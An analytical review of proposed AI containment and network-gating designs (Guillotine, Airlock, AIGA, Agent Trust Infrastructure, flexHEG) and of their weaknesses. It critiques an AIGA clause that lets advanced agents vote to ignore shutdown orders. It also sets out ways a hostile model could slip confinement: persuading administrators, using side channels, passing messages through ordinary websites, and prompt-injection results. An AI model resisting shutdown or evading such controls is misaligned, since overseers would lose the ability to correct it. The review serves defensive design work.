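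### Does a missing proof mean that a system is unsafe?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property that cannot be proved can be violated, and a powerful, malicious AI might find a way to violate it.

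In principle, someone could determine whether a completely described finite machine is safe by listing every state it can reach and looking for a bad one. If none is bad, the list is a proof of safety. Otherwise, the path to the bad state shows how the machine can violate the safety requirement. But a proof may exist without anyone being able to find it. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, too many to list, and there may be no other proof short enough to use. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system can be broken, but it does mean that nobody can be certain the system is safe, which is a good reason to want proofs for the most dangerous equipment.

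Even a valid proof shows only that a system meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro recount that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the correct code would still have met its specification. They want people to write the specifications with help from AI. Because "Don't harm humans" is hard to formalise, they propose starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

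The proof also depends on an accurate mathematical description of the machine. In ordinary arithmetic, dividing −7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, because remainders can't be negative, but the programming language C gives −2. If a programmer wrote the toy gateway in C and the model output −7, the gateway would look for a destination numbered −2, which isn't on the list. The proof would still be correct, but only for a program that uses ordinary arithmetic.

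A similar mismatch can occur in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a chip backdoor built from a hidden capacitor. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it gives an attacker access. A proof about the chip's intended logic would leave out the capacitor. They list as open problems how to bound the difference between a device and its mathematical model, and how to prove that a device will detect every physically possible attack.

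The completeness argument is weakest when the safety property concerns the outside world, which nobody can describe completely. In that case, the absence of a proof shows only that the system does harm in some world the axioms allow, which may not be the actual world.

### Guarantees about other people's computers and bodies

Most published criticism concerns such claims about the outside world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological guarantees some proposals ask for would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified tools but says that they can't replace work on AI safety, and that developers who built them instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete.

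Current engineering practice supports the critics. NASA engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification could rule out certain design errors, but the engineers had no proof that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail on the way down. Biological simulation is further behind. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an artificially reduced set of genes. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a model would have to simulate human bodies over years.

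The problem arises even between computers. A proof that a program will never damage another system has to describe that system too, whereas a proof that the program resists attack is mainly about the program itself. Suppose a series of ordinary queries from an agent triggers an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule this out, the proof would need an exact description of that server, including the bug, and of every other server the agent might contact. This is especially serious for a network gate, because the reason to connect is to affect other machines. It is much easier to prove that traffic goes only to approved addresses than to prove that it does no harm there.

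Omohundro has replied to critics that designers can build systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify arbitrary systems. The first safety rules could be digital versions of rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. Omohundro also argues that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models based on those laws.

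The first reply is convincing for processors, locks and gateways, because their designers choose every part, but it doesn't help with human bodies or other people's old servers. The appeal to physics is weaker still, because knowing the equations for every particle in a body doesn't mean we can solve them. Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger case against relying on testing, which can reveal problems but can't show that there are none.

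### What AI can now prove

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI was yet good enough at verifying code for their plan. AI has improved quickly since then. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title, reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing programs meet their specifications had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In a harder task, which Tegmark calls vericoding, a person supplies only the specification and the AI writes both the program and the proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a system in which the user must supply more of the proof.

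Those figures are now a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's Claude model wrote the proof largely by itself in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The work most relevant to requiring a safety check before connection came in October, when Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source code for faults by feeding it unusual inputs. By comparison, people needed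 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system.

One typical result shows that a test program using a library on a RISC-V processor can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does one thing at a time. The proof is about the compiled code that the processor executes, so it avoids the mismatch between arithmetic and C in the toy gateway. But a library could satisfy this theorem and still return wrong answers.

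As proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the verification company Runtime Verification discuss a case in which Claude restated an agent toolkit's code in formal logic, leading to 16 proposed code changes to fix bugs and timing errors. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can have bugs.

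All of these results, including Claude's proofs about other programs, concern mathematics or conventional software. None of them establishes how Claude itself will behave. But much of a gate is conventional software, including the program that reads attestation reports, the policy checker and the code in the switch. AI-written proofs could remove whole classes of bugs from these parts of the trusted computing base, even if the AI system requesting a connection remains unverified.

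### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies this division of labour to actions. Every command from the AI must pass through a small rule enforcement module, which checks it before it reaches the equipment. The paper does not try to verify the AI itself.

The main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on its own computer and sends steering, acceleration and braking commands to a separate controller connected to the car's sensors and machinery. The module on the controller checks each command against the rules and the state of the car. A rule might set a maximum steering angle that depends on the car's speed, and the module would reduce any larger angle to the maximum. It can also replace a forbidden command with an instruction to do nothing, but doing nothing may be dangerous at high speed, so the rules must specify a better alternative. The module contains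 no machine learning or randomness. Its designers restrict it to simple logic on a limited range of inputs so that engineers can test it exhaustively or verify it formally.

Specialists such as traffic experts write the rules in nearly ordinary language, and a program translates them into formal rules. An official then signs the rules on an offline computer, using a secret key that never leaves a chip in a USB device. The system can require several officials to sign. The module loads new rules only if the signature matches a public key built into it. A second offline computer signs the module itself, and a TPM-based platform in the controller checks that signature before the module starts.

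Wang and colleagues assume an AI that wants a catastrophe, has "infinite intelligence" and knows every vulnerability in the system. They then make three further assumptions:

- H1: the AI and the equipment it controls are on physically separate devices.
- H2: the AI attacks only through software and networks.
- H3: people can write rules that, if fully enforced, prevent the foreseeable dangers.

They list nine ways the system could fail. The table combines two of them, because the same defence covers both.

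| Possible failure | What is meant to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The module has a bug | Exhaustive testing and formal verification, which the security proof assumes have succeeded |
| The rules are inadequate | H3 |
| The AI reaches the steering or brakes directly | H1, H2 and access limits in the controller's operating system |
| Someone alters the module or the signing software | Signature checks by the trusted platform |
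| An attacker takes over the operating system | The trusted platform's checks on start-up and software |
| An attacker takes over the trusted platform | H2 and the platform's protection of itself |
| Someone alters the rules | The signature on the rules |
| The secret key leaks | The chip that holds it, with H2 excluding physical extraction |

H3 assumes that the specification is adequate. Wang and colleagues say that the completeness of the rules is outside the paper's scope. In their formal proof, H3 becomes the premise that some set of rules turns every command into an acceptable one. The rest of the proof is meant to show that the controller applies those rules unaltered. The module will therefore not prevent a danger that the rules fail to cover.

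H2 excludes physical attacks on the chips. As worded, it also excludes persuading an official to sign a bad rule, which is strange when the adversary has infinite intelligence. Requiring several signatures makes persuasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

Some weaknesses remain even under the three assumptions. A start-up check can show that the operating system is the approved version, but not that this version is free of flaws. The design uses Linux on the controller, which has to accept messages from the AI. An AI that knows every vulnerability might exploit one after start-up without altering any signed file. This software attack would be within the limits of H2, and signatures wouldn't prevent it. A formally verified operating system core and message handler would be a better defence.

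The tests of the prototype covered much less than this threat model. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to plan routes on ten random maps of each of three sizes. On its own, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and asked the model to try again, success rose to 100% at all three sizes. In other tests, Linux refused to run an altered module or open an altered rule file, and it blocked another program from reaching the simulated machinery. These results show that the parts work together and stop some expected forms of tampering, but they provide little evidence that the system would stop an intelligent attacker looking for unexpected ones.

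### Can cryptography withstand any intelligence?

Wang and colleagues claim that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They imagine 8 billion people, each with a 128-core processor that tests one key per core in every clock cycle. Finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years on average.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't apply to RSA-3072, ECDSA or Ed25519, the signature methods the paper names. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor it can recover the private key. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every key, which is why standards bodies retired 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures. Cryptographers estimate that breaking RSA-3072, or the usual 256-bit versions of the other two, would take around 2^128 steps. At one step per clock cycle, the same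 imaginary computers would need about 3.5 billion years.

That is still far out of reach, but it describes the best attacks anyone knows, and nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. An infinitely intelligent adversary would know the fastest method possible. Researchers already know a method that would break all three signature systems on a sufficiently large quantum computer. Designers can switch to signatures intended to resist quantum computers, but these also rest on unproved assumptions.

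The formal proof in *Governable AI* takes three properties of cryptography as axioms: each public key matches exactly one private key, checking a signature with the matching key recovers the signed data, and two different files never have the same hash. These axioms don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that any file passing the signature check must have been signed with the right key. The axioms allow a signature made with the wrong key on one file to pass as a signature on another, which would be a forgery. Adding an axiom that forgery is impossible would close this gap. Cryptographers assume something similar, but only for attackers with limited computing power.

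A result from October 2026 shows that a long-standing assumption about computational difficulty can fail. The problem 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published the next day, gave another refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered.

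A faster algorithm for 3-SAT could matter to a gate because an attacker can translate forging a signature into a 3-SAT problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main theorem's speed tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm gives an attacker no practical advantage. Anthropic's theorem likewise concerns how running time grows as the problem gets larger, and doesn't provide an attack on any signature system.

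## How would isolation software and internet protocols enforce the gate?

The module in *Governable AI* checks the commands an AI sends to one machine, such as a car. A network gate must control what an AI system sends to other computers, and its designers must decide where to put that control. Guillotine, the hypervisor for dangerous models, puts it in the machine that runs the model. The AI Governance and Accountability Protocol gives it to regional authorities, cloud companies and internet providers. Agent Trust Infrastructure puts it at the entrance to each organisation that receives requests from other people's agents.

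### Separate processors for the model and its supervisor

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it confines and shares their caches, which are small stores of recently used data. When the hypervisor pushes a program's data out of a cache, that data takes longer to fetch, so the program can learn about the hypervisor's activity by timing its own memory accesses. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. Mickens and colleagues want to stop a hostile model from learning how its confinement works, so Guillotine's model cores run only the model, its hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor, and no wiring connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory.

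A hypervisor core has complete access to a model core. It can pause the model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. It can also prevent the model core from running any code that wasn't there at the start, so that the model can't write an improved version of its own program and run it. But if the approved software includes an interpreter, which is a program that follows instructions stored as ordinary data, the model could get around this protection by writing new instructions for the interpreter.

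The model reaches the outside world only through ports, channels that the hypervisor grants and supervises. To send something over the network, the model writes a request into a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core. That core reads the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card and puts the reply in the shared memory. Guillotine forbids programs from bypassing the hypervisor, which some network cards allow for speed. The hardware also limits how often the model can signal, so it can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

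The same rule applies to accelerators such as graphics processors, so the supervisor would have to handle every request the model makes to them. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run. They haven't built it, so the added expense is unknown.

The attestation before loading might not reveal that a model had persuaded a technician to plug in extra hardware, so Mickens and colleagues also want tamper-evident chips and regular human inspections. Regulators could use audit computers to request attestation from running machines over the network.

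The hypervisor presents its regulator-signed certificate during the TLS handshake, but the other computer doesn't have to act on it. A website that ignored the field identifying a Guillotine hypervisor would treat the model like any other visitor. The ban on connections between Guillotine hypervisors covers only direct ones, so two models could leave messages for each other on an ordinary website unless their hypervisors recognised what they were doing.

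### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine can tighten a model's confinement in steps:

1. **Standard:** the model can use its ports under normal supervision.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed records.
3. **Severed:** the model can't use any port, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine its memory or give it simulated inputs.
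4. **Offline:** all the cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. **Decapitation:** the machinery damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

The hypervisor software can move the model to a stricter isolation level by itself, but never to a looser one. Seven administrators at a control console can change the level in either direction, if at least five agree to loosen it or three agree to tighten it.

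A model would therefore have to persuade five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also have to persuade five to block a justified shutdown, because any three honest administrators could order one. If the model had a 20% chance of persuading each administrator, independently of the others, its chance of persuading at least five would be only about 0.5%. The real chance could be much higher, because an argument that works on one administrator is likely to work on their colleagues.

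The low threshold for tightening isolation is sensible for the reversible levels, but as written it also lets three of the seven administrators destroy the data centre. The offline level already cuts every cable, so it would be reasonable to require more votes for anything beyond it.

The console and the hypervisor cores exchange a heartbeat, a signal that each sends the other at regular intervals. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. An attacker who stopped the console's signal would disconnect the model instead of freeing it. A faulty cable would have the same effect, so such a model is unsuitable for a service that can't stop without warning. The hypervisor also restarts into the offline level if one of its internal checks fails.

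Apart from these failures and the administrators' votes, only the black-box misbehaviour detector can trigger tighter isolation. The hypervisor can supply it with the model's inputs, outputs and internal states. Mickens and colleagues mention existing techniques that could use this information to screen prompts, filter answers, or alter or interrupt the model's internal computation when it starts to produce something harmful. But a model could stay at the standard isolation level for a long time if it sent only ordinary-looking requests until it had an opportunity to do harm.

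Guillotine is a design from a 2025 operating systems workshop, with no prototype or tests. Mickens and colleagues recommend formally verifying its hypervisor, though they describe this work as notoriously labour-intensive. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have made such verification much more practical.

### Airlock: a prototype with two protected machines

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, presents a related system built without designing new chips. An AI agent and its supervisor run in separate virtual machines, each protected by a trusted execution environment. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own, only one channel for network traffic and one for files, both of which lead to the supervisor.

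The user gives the supervisor a list of the destinations the agent may contact and the files it may read or write. The user also supplies any passwords and access keys, but the agent receives only fake ones. When the agent sends a request to an approved destination, the supervisor replaces any fake password or key with the real one. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would not have the user's real passwords or keys.

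The supervisor also records the agent's connections and file operations in a ledger on another company's servers or, in the prototype, on Microsoft's cloud. Nobody can change or delete an entry, even after taking over the supervisor. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored a record of it. The supervisor's attestation covers both machines, so a booking website, for example, could check that a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy. This would make the website a relying party in a network gate.

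The prototype uses Arm's design for protected virtual machines, which no commercial processor supported at the time. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore measured the prototype's speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. They ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw, an AI agent. The average time rose 7%, from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, and reached 95 seconds with the ledger. The network channel lost at least half its capacity, but this mattered little because the agent spent most of its time waiting for its AI model to respond.

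That model ran on OpenAI's servers, outside the protected machines. Airlock confines the software that carries out a model's decisions, while Guillotine would confine the model itself. Airlock also leaves some side channels open, because its two machines can share parts of a processor.

These experiments measured speed and did not test resistance to attack. The argument for Airlock's security is based on its design and assumes that the processor, the firmware and the supervisor all work correctly. Even if they do, an agent can misuse a service it has permission to contact. Abdollahi and colleagues write that attestation "does not prove that an agent is honest".

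### A licensing system for agents

Guillotine and Airlock protect the outside world from one machine at a time. In *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, Aylward (2026) proposes a system for the whole internet, in which regional authorities would certify AI agents, monitor them and cut off those that break the rules.

An operator first applies to an authority, describes what the agent is for and assesses its risks. The authority tests the agent's capabilities and tries to make it misbehave in an isolated environment. It then assigns the agent to one of five risk tiers and issues a certificate. The tier depends on factors such as how much harm the agent could do, how independently it acts, whether it can modify itself and whether its actions can be undone.

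| Tier | Examples | Evidence or protection required | Check-in | Time allowed offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software attestation | Every 24 hours | No limit |
| T1, low | Coding assistants | Software attestation and an audit | Every hour | No limit |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a TEE | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure, AGI | Several TEEs and a hardware security module, a device that guards secret keys | Continuous | 5 minutes |
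| T4, restricted | Weapons, export-controlled AGI | An air gap and control by several parties | Real time | None |

Aylward calls these values "illustrative and tunable". At each check-in, the agent sends the authority fresh evidence of its condition. If the evidence is acceptable, the authority returns a liveness token, which is a signed statement that identifies the agent's key and this particular installation and expires at a set time. Other services must check the token before they deal with the agent. Repeated check-ins are meant to catch an agent that starts in good condition and changes later. The section on failures of attestation discusses how much can go wrong between check-ins.

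Some of the table's entries are hard to reconcile. A T4 system must be physically disconnected from the network, but it must also check in continually and can't operate offline. To check in, it would need some dedicated link, which the draft doesn't describe. At the other end, a coding assistant must check in every hour but may work offline indefinitely, so a missed check-in alone can't justify stopping it.

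Each agent contains a kernel, which here means a small trusted program, not the core of the operating system. The AI model runs outside the kernel, which intercepts critical operations such as running code, changing files and using the network. The kernel also keeps a log and implements a kill switch. The agent must not be able to modify the kernel, disable the log or, from T2 upwards, bypass the approval requirement.

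When an agent attempts a critical operation, the kernel looks for a stored policy that allows it. If there isn't one, the kernel sends the request to the authority, which can allow the operation, deny it or refer it to a person. One sample policy approves payments of up to $1,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a finance board. For T3 agents, the authority should respond within 100 milliseconds. High-risk approvals require agreement between at least two regions, and a signal in optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. Regions on different continents could easily miss the deadline because of transmission time alone.

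The draft forbids changes to the kernel at every tier, but its list of update types includes kernel updates, and operators would need some way to fix security flaws. For T0 and T1 agents, the kernel proves its integrity by computing a keyed hash of its own code. A modified kernel that still had the key could pass this check by hashing a saved copy of the original code. Older network checks had the same lying-endpoint problem.

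### Attestation from several manufacturers

For T3 and T4, Aylward wants protection that doesn't depend on a single manufacturer. The kernel and the AI model must run in an environment protected by at least two kinds of trusted hardware, such as a processor's TEE and a separate security chip. Each kind of hardware produces its own signed report, and the authority accepts the agent only if all the reports are valid. Aylward argues that an attacker would then need to exploit unknown flaws in several hardware designs at once.

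That is true only if each component independently checks the same software. A small security chip can't run a large AI model, and a TPM relies on other components to send it measurements. If the measurements come from the main processor, an attacker who controls that processor may be able to send the security chip false measurements, which it will sign.

Aylward also expects this to prevent a "shadow process attack", in which an agent does some of its thinking outside the monitored environment. But two valid reports about one machine don't rule out the agent also using another. The kernel's control of network traffic would be a more relevant defence, because the agent has to exchange messages with the other machine.

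### Who can overrule the authority?

The protocol lets a group of the most capable agents, T3 or T4, vote on a valid shutdown order that they consider anomalous. If more than 75% reject it, the group ignores the order, limits itself to pre-approved operations and alerts a human review board. Aylward gives the example of an order that would shut down a hospital.

An authority could be hacked or coerced, but this remedy lets AI systems judge whether to obey an order to stop, and agents running the same model could all make the same mistake or share a bad motive. Guillotine's rule is safer because its software can tighten the isolation without permission, but only people can loosen it. For the hospital, the authority could require signatures from several regions before a shutdown, as the protocol already does for whole fleets of agents.

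AI systems also help to approve changes to agents. Five models, which the draft calls the Warden Triumvirate, review each proposed update. The authority approves the update automatically if three models consider it low-risk, but must refer it to people if any model considers it high-risk. Both rules would apply if three models considered an update low-risk and two considered it high-risk, so the draft needs to specify that referral takes precedence, given the purpose of the review.

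### Network-level quarantine

An authority can quarantine an agent that fails certification, repeatedly breaks the rules or has a kernel that fails an integrity check. The process would work as follows:

1. The authority puts the agent on a signed quarantine list, which other authorities also attest to. It publishes a new list every 15 minutes through several channels, including the internet's directory of names and its routing system.
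2. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google check agents' certificates and refuse to serve those on the list.
3. Internet providers block the agent's traffic with firewalls and with filters based on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach.
4. The operator faces fines and liability for damage, and loses insurance cover.
5. The operator can appeal to an independent board, which handles emergencies faster.

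Refusal by cloud companies is the most precise of these measures, since they would check the agent's own certificate. BGP filters act only on network addresses. Blocking an address cuts off everyone who shares it, including any approved agents on the same laptop, and the quarantined agent may be able to move to another address. Aylward deliberately ties an agent's identity to a key instead of a network location, so for the filters to work, someone would have to keep matching keys to addresses.

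Aylward hopes operators will join because certification would give their agents access to customers, insurance and cloud discounts. No company is known to have agreed to take part, and the draft reports no implementation or test.

Aylward submitted the protocol as an individual Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Aylward (2025) posted the first version under the same title in November, and it expired in May 2026. The January 2026 version was due to expire on 30 July, and by 18 November the IETF's directory of drafts contained neither that version nor a newer one. The proposal therefore appears to have lapsed.

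A shorter draft from the same month has a confusingly similar name, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026). It would require agents in the two highest of its six risk classes to send a hardware-signed report every 60 seconds. An order to terminate an agent would go to the secure part of the processor, which would make the agent's memory unusable and erase its keys. The draft was due to expire on 17 July.

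### Checking agents from other organisations

An organisation can protect its own services without waiting for a worldwide authority. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose that organisations check one another's agents directly. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and gives its public key to its partners. An authority can certify only its own organisation's agents, so a criminal who took it over couldn't issue valid certificates for another organisation's agents.

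A request from an agent meets four checks. The first confirms that the agent signed the request with its own key, and the second that a partner organisation issued its certificate. The third, attestation, compares three things with approved versions:

- the AI model that is running
- the agent's tools
- a hash of its system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator gives the model

The fourth check applies fixed rules each time an agent uses a tool. For example, a rule might let one organisation read another's records but never change them. The system also keeps a signed log of the actions it allows.

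Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with university-style offices, such as admissions and financial aid. Their security experiments used two of these organisations, five language models and 14 kinds of attack. They planned 75 trials for each attack, running each of five wordings three times on each model. A panel of five AI models judged whether the system had stopped the attack.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
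|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions (prompt injection) | 51% | 52% |
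| A request combines private data from two offices (collusion) | 31% | 32% |

The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% over all 14, and from 40% to 80% over the 11 that Nguyen and Husain tested at every stage. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%). The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

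The model-replacement attack is the best argument for attestation, because the substitute did its job normally and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. Without ATI, the other attacks failed only when the model happened to refuse. One model stopped 93% of the prompt injections and two others stopped none.

Prompt injection stayed almost unchanged because the agent, its model and its instructions had all been approved. Collusion looked the same as legitimate work that needs data from two offices, so Nguyen and Husain chose to flag it in the log instead of blocking it.

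The overall 84% figure depends on the choice of attacks and doesn't predict how the system would do against real attackers. If prompt injections made up half of the attacks and the success rate for each kind stayed the same, the figure would be about 69%. Some differences in the results are also noise. Nguyen and Husain found that results for attacks the checks didn't address varied by 10 to 25 percentage points.

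### What happens further down the chain

Agents often pass work to other agents, but in the simulation attestation happened only once, when a request first entered the group of organisations. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that agents the request reached later, in another office or organisation, "are not checked again". When a request moved between organisations, the only check on entry was whether the partner had been expelled, although the rules for using tools still applied.

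Suppose an approved agent in the admissions office asks an agent at a second university to confirm an applicant's grades, but someone has secretly replaced the second agent's model. Because only the first agent had to pass attestation, the first university may act on a false answer. Nguyen and Husain say a real deployment should check the receiving agent at each step and send the caller's signature and certificate with the request.

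The measurements also need better protection. The simulation identified a tool by its name and the name of the file module it came from, so altered code under the same names might pass. The simulation also ran as a single program, without signed reports or a hardware root of trust. Nguyen and Husain have since released a separate package in which the caller's host signs a report and the receiving organisation compares it with the approved versions. Their experimental results come from the simulation, not the package. They warn that a compromised host can falsify the report. Running the agent inside a TEE, as Airlock does, would address part of this weakness.

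### Comparing the three proposals

None of the three proposals includes its own test of whether an AI model is safe. Guillotine relies on the unspecified detector, the AI Governance and Accountability Protocol relies on the authorities' certification tests, and Agent Trust Infrastructure relies on each organisation's decision about which models to approve.

| | Guillotine | AI Governance and Accountability Protocol | Agent Trust Infrastructure |
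|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | The chips and hypervisor, then the model's traffic and internal state | The agent's capabilities, its kernel and its critical operations | The caller's key and certificate, the agent's model, tools and system prompt, and its use of tools |
| Timing | Before the model loads, then continuously | At certification, at each check-in and before critical operations | When a request first enters, then at each use of a tool |
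| Who or what checks | The control terminal, hypervisor and detector | Regional authorities and the agent's kernel | A monitor outside the AI model, run by the receiving organisation |
| What it can block | Individual ports or the whole machine | Single operations, cloud services or internet access | A request or a single use of a tool |
| Evidence that it works | None yet, as it is only a design | None yet, as it is only a draft | A simulation in which it raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% |

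## Could the gate be built into AI chips and data centres?

Guillotine would need processors that nobody has built. Other researchers base their proposals on the accelerators AI companies already buy. The largest models need thousands of these chips, and only a few companies design them, so a large developer would find it hard to avoid a check attached to the chips.

Most of this work aims to let rival governments check each other's data centres. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure nobody can break them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out how to build a flexHEG system. They would add a small computer that checks how an accelerator is used, and a sealed enclosure that protects both. The system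 is flexible because the rules can change after the hardware has shipped.

### The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the interlock

The small computer, or guarantee processor, collects information such as the accelerator's memory contents, network traffic or power use and checks it against the rules. It can sign a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model or its data. Petrie and Aarne want an open-source design, so that people who distrust the chip maker can examine it.

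The enclosure stops the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one disables the accelerator. For example, a thin conductor could run through the walls, and cutting it would change its electrical properties. The enclosure would then send a destructive voltage into the chip or ignite a fast-burning material on its surface. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, but a binding rule about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner who no longer minded being caught could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

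An attacker might feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside its main data path. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on that path. All data and instructions have to pass through it, so the guarantee processor can inspect and block them without relying on the accelerator's internal workings.

They think the most promising place for the interlock is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre. The card already handles the traffic between servers, and it is usually simpler than a main processor. Other companies can also replace it, as Amazon does in Nvidia's racks.

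The card also has less data to handle. An Nvidia H100 accelerator moves about 3,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, 900 over direct links to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these three flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the accelerator's own, respectively.

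However, the card can't monitor traffic on the direct links between accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators with such links, so a model that fits in one rack could do nearly all its work unmonitored by the interlock. The card could read the accelerators' memory as well, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify what it reads.

### Permission before sending

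The part of flexHEG closest to a network gate is a procedure for joining accelerators into a cluster:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the recipients on its list.
3. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys. It can also limit the time or bandwidth.
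4. The guarantee processor chooses a fresh secret key for its outgoing data and sends it to the recipients, encrypted with their public keys.
5. The recipients can check the approval before they use the key. Any other machine receives data it can't read.

Petrie and Aarne designed this mainly for rules about computing power. Their most detailed example counts the arithmetic operations that went into a model, which regulators use as a rough proxy for its capabilities. A single running total would count some work twice. If one accelerator did 2,000 operations and passed the result to another, which did 1,000 more and sent it back marked 3,000, the first would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. To avoid this, each interlock keeps a separate count for every accelerator that contributed. Two models with the same total can still behave very differently.

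### Licences that expire

A set number of authorised parties must sign any update to the rules. If five governments held keys and the chips required four signatures, no single government could impose or block a change. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures to replace the rules completely than to adjust them slightly.

Operators could still decline to install an update they disliked. Hardware-enabled licensing addresses this by ensuring that an accelerator stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Each licence states the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. If licences last 90 days and the rules change the day after an operator renews, the operator can keep the old rules for another 89 days. Shorter licences reduce this delay but add the burden of more frequent renewals.

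A licence is a small signed file, so it can reach a chip that has no internet connection, for example through a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only. A regulator could also withhold the next licence until auditors had seen evidence of compliance. This kind of licensing controls whether a model can run. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might provide a simple version of it on existing accelerators.

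Whoever signs the licences can also shut down other people's data centres. One protection is a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke and that lets the chips keep working at reduced speed. But if those rules contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the data centre owners' cooperation.

### Monitoring chips that nobody trusts

FlexHEG depends on a processor that everyone involved trusts. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working draft by Cankaya, argues that such trust is almost impossible between rival states, because either might have tampered with any chip it made. The proposed system instead controls where information can go, using simple parts that both sides can inspect. A fibre splitter, for example, copies a light signal through fused strands of glass and contains no electronics.

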